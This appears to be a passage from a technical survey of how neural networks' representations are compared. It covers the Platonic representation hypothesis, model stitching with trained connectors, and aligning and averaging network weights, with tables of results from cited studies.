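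The evidence from trees is weaker than it looks, however, because a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, only the link from 1 to 10 adds global information. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that image and language models shared, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs, but it is unresolved whether that matching increases with model size.

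Shi and colleagues order all these tests by strength in a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it must also pass the other. The strongest test requires all distances between inputs to be the same in both models. A weaker test requires only that both models rank the pairs of inputs in the same order, from closest to furthest. Tests that compare neighbour sets or spanning trees are weaker still, and neither of these implies the other. The idealized Platonic hypothesis requires models to pass the strongest test, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, comes from near the bottom of the lattice.

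In the 136 pairs of image and language models that Shi and colleagues compared, the models typically differ in which inputs are closer together, as well as in how far apart they are. The difference would be milder if both models in a pair ordered all distances the same way and one only stretched large distances more, as with the four points on a line. But allowing for any such stretching typically explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did.

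### When more data is not enough

The lattice account also makes testable predictions about independently trained runs. Its simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx, where E and W are weight matrices. W can undo any invertible change to E, so the data can't determine which version of E a run learns. Shi and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps keeps EEᵀ − WᵀW at its initial value. Two runs therefore stretch the same space differently, however much data they train on.

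In the experiment, none of the 48 pairs of runs trained without weight decay on finite samples agreed closely enough on neighbours, distances or CKA to meet limits fixed in advance. With weight decay, which favours small weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. In this small case, more data alone did not make the distances converge, but adding a preference for small weights did. This favours the third reason for convergence over the first.

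Image classifiers followed the theory less closely. Shi and colleagues had predicted that classifiers trained without weight decay would not reliably agree on which images were neighbours in the features that feed the final layer, but all 96 pairs of runs agreed when trained on 250,000 images. The distances between images still differed across runs more than the theory's ideal case would allow, and weight decay removed that excess.

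### What the models might be converging towards

A claim of convergence is hard to test without some idea of the endpoint. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, based on an idealized learner that tries to distinguish events that happened close together from events picked at random. Its best solution makes the dot product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

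PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If two events each occur in 10 per cent of time windows and occur together in 5 per cent, they coincide five times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is log 5. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one text, the PMI is the same for the images as for the texts, so ideal learners of images and of text would arrive at the same dot products. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and one caption can fit many pictures, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them.

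Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further problems. Datasets may differ in which things occur together, and a few thousand dimensions may be too few to reproduce a table of co-occurrences among billions of items. They propose a different endpoint, a list of which attributes each object has. In their model, a representation is

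f(x) = A(z ∘ m) + noise

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes x has, such as "animal" or "furry". It is the same for every model, but the strengths m, the directions A that stand for the attributes, and the noise depend on the model. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

If each object has few attributes and the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two objects' representations depends mainly on how many attributes they share. A cat and a dog share many of theirs, so they are close together in any good model. The exact distance also depends on the strength of each attribute, which can differ between models. This would explain why models agree on which objects are close together but may not agree on the overall geometry.

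Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and mixed models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original representations, especially across kinds of data. Subtracting each model's average representation increased the overlap for every pair. A test on English words supported the noise term. Overlap was higher for common words, as agreement between seeds is, and the drop for rarer words was proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Estimation error depends on the number of samples in the same way. The pattern held among words of a single type and among those that every model reads as one token.

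The evidence for the attributes themselves is less direct. Bangachev and colleagues discarded sparse features that were active on very many or very few inputs before comparing the rest, and this filtering could account for part of the gain. The features also depend on the autoencoder's random seed, so we can't rely on a single run to recover the true list. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters.

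### Whether agreement shows one reality

Even perfect agreement between models would not establish what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue this using what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". A record of what causes the state can't show which description is right, because it fits both.

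Comparing two models does not resolve this, because both may respond to the horse in the same way, just as accurate language models often share wrong answers. Neighbour overlap would count a shared confusion as agreement, so it can't distinguish a shared understanding of reality from a shared error. Landau and Keren accept the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the Platonic reading leaves the endpoint of convergence unclear. The underlying events are not a representation, so representations could not converge to them.

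The PMI proposal partly answers that second objection because it specifies a set of dot products, though only for an idealized world. It doesn't answer Fodor's objection. Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories on which a state's content depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it. On that view, a researcher has to examine both a representation's geometry and what it does in a particular task.

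In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. The models had the same design but used features from different frozen image networks. Over ten passes through the data, models built on two other transformers generally grew more similar in geometry to one built on DINOv2, as measured by shared neighbours, while the model built on a ResNet remained dissimilar. The ResNet version also planned worst in four of the five environments, so the gap may reflect ability as well as architecture. To test whether the models could use each other's representations, the researchers joined layers from different models through small trained adapters. Several of the combined models could still plan with little loss of performance.

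## Joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another

Joining the world models with adapters was an example of stitching, which tests whether one network's late layers can still do their task when given representations from another network's early layers.

### Freezing, cutting and connecting

To stitch two trained networks, A and B, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Freeze both networks, so that their weights can no longer change.
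2. Cut each network at a layer ℓ, and keep A's layers up to ℓ and B's layers after it.
3. Insert a small connecting layer s, the connector, between the two parts.
4. Train only the connector.
5. Compare the joined network's test accuracy with that of the intact networks.

With A≤ℓ for A's early layers and B>ℓ for B's late layers, the joined network computes

joined(x) = B>ℓ( s( A≤ℓ(x) ) )

The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus B's error. Suppose B classifies 94 per cent of test images correctly and the joined network 92.5 per cent. The penalty is 1.5 percentage points, and the accuracy relative to B is 92.5 / 94, or 98.4 per cent. A negative penalty means B's late layers work better with A's early layers than with B's own. Unlike CKA, the penalty can change when A and B swap roles.

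For the toy networks in the first section, one connector takes the two-unit network's first hidden number, subtracts the second, and adds 1. Its penalty is zero on inputs of −1 or more.

A connector has to undo differences that don't matter, such as the order of the units, without being able to learn the task by itself. Researchers usually choose an affine map, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant to each entry. In a convolutional network, the connector applies the same map at every position in the image. If both layers produce 64 numbers per position, the connector has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 parameters, compared with about 11 million in a whole ResNet-18.

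### The case for interchangeable layers

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They joined the early layers of three image classifiers to the late layers of AlexNet, which by itself has an error of 43 per cent on ImageNet. One classifier was trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of both.

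| Cut after convolutional layer | Error with ImageNet network (%) | Error with mixed network (%) | Error with Places network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The first layer was fully interchangeable whatever the training data, but by the fifth, the penalty ranged from 7 points for the ImageNet network to 22 for the Places network. Without a connector, the error was above 99 per cent, because separately trained networks have no common order of units. (Networks that started from the same trained weights, such as fine-tuned copies of BERT, are a different matter.)

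Two studies in 2021 argued more broadly that separately trained networks are alike inside. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) asked whether each successful network has its own incompatible internals or all successful networks have much the same ones. They trained pairs of networks from different initializations, using CIFAR-10 for ResNets of several widths and depths and a five-layer convolutional network, and synthetic images of the same kind for a vision transformer. Stitching the two networks in a pair together lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points at any layer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues conjectured that two networks trained with the same recipe can almost always be stitched at every layer with little loss, which they call stitching connectivity.

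The networks also remained compatible when the training method changed. Self-supervised networks learn representations from images without labels, and a simple classifier added on top then learns the categories. When Bansal and colleagues stitched such networks into one trained with labels on ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, although CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

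Some penalties were negative, meaning that stitching improved accuracy. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. A symmetric score such as CKA can show that two layers differ but not which is better. However, the added connector might raise accuracy by itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) tests for this with a control called self-stitching, which puts the same connector into each intact network at the same point.

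To check that the connector wasn't learning the task itself, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network's early layers into a trained network. The joined network lost a lot of accuracy when the cut was deep but little when it came after the first few layers, so a successful stitch near the input is little evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. They also tried retraining all of the late layers instead of a connector. That gave the joined network so much freedom that the results could be similar whether the early layers were trained or untrained.

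Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They stitched together pairs of networks with different initializations. The pairs were 10-layer convolutional networks and ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1s trained on celebrity photographs, each with 40 labels. ResNet-20 pairs kept nearly all their accuracy when joined at most layers. The worst result, from joining them after the first convolutional layer, was 80 per cent of the intact network's accuracy. Wider networks did better.

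Csiszárik and colleagues forced most of the entries in the connector's matrix to zero, so that each unit could draw on only a few units of the other network. Accuracy held up well at first but eventually fell as they zeroed more entries, which suggests that the units of two separately trained networks usually don't match one to one.

### Training on the task or fitting directly

A researcher can train the connector in two ways. Task training chooses s to minimise the joined network's error on the task:

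average of loss( B>ℓ( s( A≤ℓ(x) ) ), correct answer )

Direct fitting ignores the answers and makes the connector's output as close as possible to B's own representation of the same input:

average of ‖ s( A≤ℓ(x) ) − B≤ℓ(x) ‖

For an affine connector, minimising the squared distance is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution.

Training the connector on the task usually gives a lower penalty than fitting it directly by regression. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct fitting worked fairly well at almost every layer of the 10-layer network and at several layers of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at others. Like CKA, regression can give little weight to a low-variance direction that the late layers depend on. Task training also did better when the connector could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 directions.

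A stitch can also fail because of how the connector was trained. Training the connector on the task from random starting values sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, whereas starting from the directly fitted connector worked consistently well. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore treat a joined network's accuracy as a lower bound on the best accuracy possible.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links stitching to the geometric scores by deriving a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, a close relative of CKA. But a low score need not mean a large penalty. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, trained the connector to lower CKA, and got it below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy.

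### How a connector can join unlike networks

Training the connector on the task lowers the penalty, which helps in building a working hybrid but is a problem for measuring similarity. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that even distant layers of small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy, although early and late layers normally perform different functions. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether the way the connector was trained explained this result.

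Researchers trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. They stitched together every pair of layers, within a network and between networks. Within one network, each layer should match itself best, since a connector that changes nothing reproduces the original network. Between two networks, the best match should be the layer at the same depth.

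| Measure | Same layer found, ResNet (%) | Same layer found, transformer (%) | Corresponding layer found in another run, ResNet (%) | Corresponding layer found in another run, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task training | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Accuracy after direct fitting | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Distance left after direct fitting | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

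Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time for the ResNets, which have eight candidate layers, and 8.3 per cent for the transformers, which have twelve. After task training, a transformer layer usually scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The test is somewhat harsh, because when many joined networks reach nearly full accuracy, tiny differences determine which layer ranks as most similar. But a measure that gives layers with different functions nearly the maximum score is weak evidence of similarity.

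Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-trained connectors send B's late layers representations that B's own early layers would never produce. The toy networks show how this is possible. At x = −5, the connector outputs −4, which the one-unit network's hidden unit could never produce because it is a ReLU. The output layer then returns −5, whereas the intact one-unit network returns −1.

To test the idea, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal representations from unusual ones. They then scored how well the detector separated the connector's output from B's own representations, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Many connectors trained on the task scored close to 1, even some that joined a layer to itself and initially changed nothing. By contrast, directly fitted connectors produced unusual-looking representations only when accuracy was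 low.

Direct fitting also did well in a test where Balogh and Jelasity removed progressively more directions from a layer and measured how much category information a simple classifier could still extract. The accuracy of the directly fitted stitch tracked the loss of information with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

The low penalties reported in 2021 came from connectors trained on the task, so they show that the late layers can be made to work with another run's representations, but not that the two runs represent images in the same way. The evidence for that is stronger at layers where fitting the connector directly to the representations also worked. It is also informative when a task-trained connector fails despite a good starting point, because it could have succeeded by using unusual representations.

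Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they have little in common. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, with 99.0 per cent accuracy, and another to classify plain patches of ten colours, which contained no digits. They then trained a connector on the colour patches, with each colour standing for one digit. The joined network classified the patches with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer they tested.

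Smith and colleagues also successfully stitched random data into a digit classifier. They drew ten random vectors, one for each category, and added noise to make 6,000 examples of each. Near the end of a ResNet-18, a layer holds 512 numbers per image, and ten random points in that space are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear map can therefore send them to any ten points that the late layers classify as the ten digits. This is also why the untrained-network control doesn't reveal the problem. An untrained network has a high penalty because it hasn't grouped the images by category, but any network that has grouped them may have a low penalty, whatever information it used.

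Training the connector on colours that stand for digits is unusual, because the receiving network never learned that task. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, Smith and colleagues used images in which the digit and the background colour both indicated the category. The early layers of a network that classified by colour alone could still be joined to the late layers of one that classified by shape alone, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network by itself.

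### Testing which changes both networks ignore

A network that classifies by colour will ignore a change of shape, and a network that classifies by shape will not. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, use this difference to make stitching more demanding:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers represent the new image x′ almost exactly as they represent x.
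2. Train the connector on the new images, with B's responses to them as the targets.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its probabilities agree with B's.

The condition in the first step is

‖A≤ℓ(x′) − A≤ℓ(x)‖ / ‖A≤ℓ(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for a small tolerance ρ. If B also treats x′ like x, the connector learns much the same map as it would from ordinary images. Otherwise it learns from the wrong targets, and the agreement falls.

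The toy networks can illustrate this if the one-unit network supplies the early layer. Its hidden unit gives 0 for both x = −1 and x = −5, so it can't distinguish them, but the two-unit network returns −1 and −5. A connector can join the two networks perfectly on ordinary inputs between −1 and 1. If −5 replaces −1 in training, the connector learns to produce −5 for both x = −1 and x = −5.

The targets have to be B's responses because correct labels would hide the difference. A responds the same way to an image and its replacement, and both have the same label, so with labels as targets the connector would learn the same thing from either one. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that training with labels gave results similar to ordinary stitching, which also suggests that the replacement images weren't simply defective.

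One experiment joined the early layers of each of four ResNet-18 networks to the late layers of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The four were the classifier itself, a run with another seed, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the category. This last network did only slightly better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In ordinary stitching, its deep layers still appeared highly similar to the classifier's, even with direct fitting. So direct fitting avoids some of the faults of task training, but it can still make two networks appear to share information when they only group images into the same categories.

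With the replacement images, agreement quickly fell to chance for the network that relied on added pixels. Among the other three, agreement declined with depth most steeply for the self-supervised network, less steeply for the run with another seed, and least steeply for the classifier stitched to itself. Networks trained from different seeds therefore seem to be insensitive to somewhat different changes to an image, even though ordinary stitching makes them look almost interchangeable. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did.

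Validating the method would require an independent standard of similarity, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that none exists. They tested only image classifiers. The replacement images start as noise and needn't resemble photographs, so some of the disagreement may reflect how B responds to strange inputs rather than ordinary ones.

### Language models from one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models from the same family. They fitted affine maps directly, one in each direction, and added a penalty to make each map undo the other. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

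| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best result came from joining the early layers of the small GPT-2 model to the late layers of the medium one, which predicted text about as well as the small model alone. Every other combination was clearly worse than either of its intact models. When the early layers of the smaller Gemma model fed the late layers of the larger one, the loss was 0.92 above the larger model's own, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models of different sizes share many features but not all.

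Mapping a smaller model's representation to the larger model's space and back increased the smaller model's loss by less than 1 per cent. This shows that the maps preserve information, but not that the larger model can use it, because none of the larger model's layers process the representation.

Researchers can also use the maps to transfer tools from one model to another. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's representation. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on the larger model's mapped representations as probes trained on the larger model itself. Transferred sparse autoencoders worked less well, and between the Gemma models they left 21 to 42 per cent of the variance unexplained. In the Pythia pair, however, starting from a transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to train a good one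 for the larger model by 30 to 50 per cent.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's representation to change its behaviour, in this case to make it answer in another language. Steering vectors transferred between the Gemma models worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages.

Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between the GPT-2 models, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra space for specific meanings while keeping a similar core for structure.

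### Language models from different developers

Models from different developers usually differ in training data and in how they divide text into tokens. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps from the final hidden layer of one model to that of another. They then applied the second model's output head, the layer that turns a representation into scores for the next token, to the mapped representations. They tested five pairs of models on 100 questions from MMLU, including one pair from a single developer.

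| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker alone (%) | Stronger alone (%) | Strong to weak (%) | Weak to strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 70 | 68 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42 | 58 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 70 | 69 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3 8B | 22 | 58 | 49 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 70 | 68 | 21 |

Mapping from the stronger model to the weaker one gave much better results than the reverse. Most of this difference reflects the first model's own ability, since the second model contributes only its output head. On average, scores fell below the first model's own by about 3 points from strong to weak and 7 from weak to strong. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points are uncertain.

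Writing longer answers was harder. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, success depended heavily on how similarly the two models divided text into tokens. The correlation between the share of matching tokens and the quality of the text was 0.90. At least 67 per cent of tokens matched in the successful pairs, compared with at most 24 per cent in the failed ones. Human raters gave even the successful pairs an average of only 3.0 out of 5, while good intact models averaged 4.5.

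Gorbett and Jana then varied the depth at which they joined Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Maps fitted a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through gave 0 per cent accuracy in both directions, and the joined models produced meaningless fragments. One block before the end, the map from Qwen to Llama reached 67 per cent, while the reverse still gave 0. At the last block, accuracy was 70 per cent from Qwen to Llama and 58 per cent from Llama to Qwen, the same as Qwen and Llama scored on their own.

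They conclude that linear compatibility is a property of the output stage and not evidence of shared reasoning. The zeros at middle depth are harder to interpret. If the mapped representations went straight to the output head, we would expect failure, because an output head can't properly decode even its own model's middle layers. Chen and colleagues did connect middle layers with moderate losses, but their models shared a family, a tokenizer and training data.

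Success at the last layer, on the other hand, is what one would expect from models that make similar predictions. A language model gives each token i a probability proportional to exp(uᵢ · h), where h is the final representation and uᵢ is a vector for that token. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore satisfies

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h

If another model with the same tokens always gives the same probabilities, its vectors and representation h′ must produce the same value as the first model's for every pair of tokens. There are far more pairs than entries in h, so these equations normally mean that multiplying h′ by one fixed matrix gives h. Gorbett and Jana cite a general result of this kind by Roeder and colleagues from 2020. Real models agree only approximately, but a good linear map between their last layers may add little to what we learn by comparing their predictions.

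## Aligning two networks' weights and averaging them

Averaging two networks' weights is a stricter test than stitching because no connector translates between the networks. The merged network can be useless even when both originals compute the same function, as in the example of the swapped two-unit network. Researchers therefore first try to change one network's weights to match the other's more closely without changing the function it computes.

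### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete lists of weights of two networks with the same architecture. The networks on the straight line between them have weights λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and λ = ½ gives the plain average. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as the largest amount by which the loss L on this line exceeds the matching weighted average of the losses at its ends:

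barrier = max over λ of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

If both networks have a loss of 0.30 and the loss peaks at 0.75 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.45. Networks with similar losses and a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training finds. The threshold for "close to zero" is usually the noise in estimating the loss from a finite sample, according to Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. The term is often used more loosely, and Sharma and colleagues themselves call two networks "essentially" connected when reordering neurons lowers the barrier a lot.

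A language model's loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, so a barrier in the loss corresponds to a drop in that probability. A barrier of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16 per cent, and a barrier of 1.53 lowers it by about 78 per cent.

### From curved paths to a conjecture about reordering

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject to work in 2018 by two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler. They found that a path of almost constant loss often connects independently trained networks, even though the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. The simplest such path has one bend. To find it, researchers place a third set of weights between the two networks and train it until the loss is low along both straight segments.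 The discovery surprised anyone who had pictured trained networks in separate valleys, but it is weak evidence of how similar the two networks are, because the bend can go wherever the loss is low.

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues studied straight-line paths between networks. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training each copy with a different data order. The copies ended up linearly connected if they had shared enough early training. Sharma and colleagues put the amount needed at about 3 per cent of total training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20 per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Kwok and colleagues found a similar early period of sensitivity in their disturbance experiments.

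Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the high barriers between runs with different initializations come from the order of the units. As *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) states the conjecture, if two networks are wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of the second network's units makes the barrier between them small. The first evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues shuffled the units of a single trained network in many ways and found that the barriers between the shuffled copies had much the same distribution as the barriers between independent runs. Independent runs could therefore be reorderings of nearly the same network, but showing that they are would require finding the reorderings.

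### Weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues provided a practical method in *Git Re-Basin*. If P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders layer ℓ of network B, the layer's weights W_ℓ become P_ℓ W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ. Weight matching chooses the orderings that bring B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's weights, so this is the same as maximizing

Σ_ℓ ⟨ W_ℓ^A , P_ℓ W_ℓ^B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ ⟩

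where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Each ordering appears in two terms of the sum, once for the weights going into a layer and once for those coming out, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Finding the best combination for all the layers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. With the neighbours held fixed, however, a single layer is easy:

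1. Pick a layer of B and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
2. For every unit i in A's layer and every unit j in B's, compute a score: the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, the same task as giving each of n workers one of n jobs, and a standard algorithm solves it exactly.
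4. Reorder B's layer accordingly and go on to another layer.
5. Keep going through the layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

For the two-unit network and its swapped copy, the right pairing scores 4 and the wrong one scores −4. In larger networks, the procedure can stop at an arrangement that is not the best overall, even though no change to a single layer would improve it.

Weight matching needs no data, whereas activation matching runs both networks on training examples and pairs the units whose outputs are closest. Sharma and colleagues found activation matching more dependable, although neither method was always better. Weight matching relies on large weights. Deleting the smallest weights hardly affected it, but deleting weights at random did. In their experiments, weight matching also failed on networks that had trained for fewer than about 80 passes through the data.

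### Repairing the averaged signal

Even well-matched units are rarely perfect copies, and averaging imperfect copies weakens the signal. If two units' inputs have the same variance v and correlate at ρ, their average has variance

v(1 + ρ) / 2

At a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the variance is lost. If every layer lost a quarter, only about 6 per cent would be left after ten layers, and the activations in the last layers would barely differ from one input to another.

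Whether this happens depends on the kind of normalization. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activity separately for each input, so it largely restores the lost spread. Batch normalization uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit the merged network. This helps to explain why *Git Re-Basin* succeeded only with layer normalization, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP*. In 2022, Jordan and colleagues extended the result to networks with batch normalization and networks with no normalization. To repair the merged network, they run some training data through it and rescale each unit's input so that its average and spread match those expected from the two original networks.

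### How much reordering achieves

The networks also have to be wide for reordering to remove the barrier. Ito and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues had to widen a ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and a VGG-16 (an older convolutional design) by a factor of four before reordering nearly removed it. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained after reordering at ResNet-20's normal width and at twice that width. The best-known examples of connected runs are therefore unusually wide networks trained on a small set of photographs.

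Within those limits, reordering has a large effect. Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10, and reordering reduced the barrier in classification error from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8.

A low barrier is only indirect evidence that the paired units do the same job, but Sharma and colleagues also tested the pairing by pruning. They pruned network A in rounds, each time removing the smallest fifth of its remaining weights and retraining the rest. They then removed the weights in network B whose positions had not survived in A, and retrained B. When they had first reordered B to match A, B regained the full accuracy of the unpruned network for up to 12 rounds of pruning, which left only about 7 per cent of the weights. Without the reordering, B fell short at every level. Since A alone determined which positions to keep and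 B was retrained by itself, the two networks' matched positions seem to have similar importance.

Kiss and colleagues found another sign that aligned networks have something in common. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the normal width and aligned them in 50 pairs. Moving each network a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner raised its test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. The same step towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step of equal length in a random direction made no difference. The gain is tiny, and was only 0.05 points at four times the normal width, but it requires the partner's weights to contain something useful in the corresponding positions.

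### What can change in a transformer without changing its function

Reordering units helps much less with transformers, because their weights can differ in many more ways without changing the function they compute. Theus and colleagues describe the main ones, as do Li and Shen (2026) in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*.

**Rotation of the residual stream.** For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Before a layer reads the stream, it normalizes it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root mean square. Rotation doesn't affect that quantity: (3, 4) and the rotated version (5, 0) both have a root mean square of about 3.54. If x is the stream, written as a row, and G is a rotation, then

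RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G

One can therefore rotate everything that the layers write into the stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it. For a rotation matrix G, each writing matrix W becomes WG and each reading matrix W becomes GᵀW. All layers share one stream, so they must all use the same G. Many older models use layer normalization, which also subtracts the average, but one can convert it exactly into RMSNorm by adjusting the neighbouring weights.

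An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes how relevant other tokens are and what to copy from them. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, so the order of the heads does not affect the result.

**Invertible changes inside a head.** The relevance a head calculates depends on its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves that product unchanged. Similarly, the matrices that determine what the head copies, W_V and W_O, can be replaced with W_V N and N⁻¹W_O for any invertible matrix N without changing their product. Rotary position encodings, which many recent models use to mark the order of tokens, restrict the choice of M.

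The layers between the attention layers have ordinary hidden units, which can be reordered as in any other network.

Weight matching extends to all of this. Orthogonal Procrustes, the method described earlier for comparing representations, finds the rotation that best fits B's reading and writing matrices to A's. To pair the heads, the researcher compares the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on M or N. The usual assignment step then matches the remaining hidden units.

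### Searching for the alignment

Theus and colleagues added a second stage, learned matching, which uses training data:

1. Start from the rotation and orderings that weight matching finds.
2. Apply them to B and blend the result with A, at a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Measure the blended network's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Adjust the rotation and orderings to lower that loss, and repeat.

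The search leaves A's weights fixed and can change B's weights only in ways that preserve B's function. Theus and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers trained with four seeds and on two small GPT-2 models, all with six layers. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, text from books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
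| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier disappeared for the vision transformers, but only when the method could rotate the residual stream. In the GPT-2 pair, the remaining barrier lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about a third.

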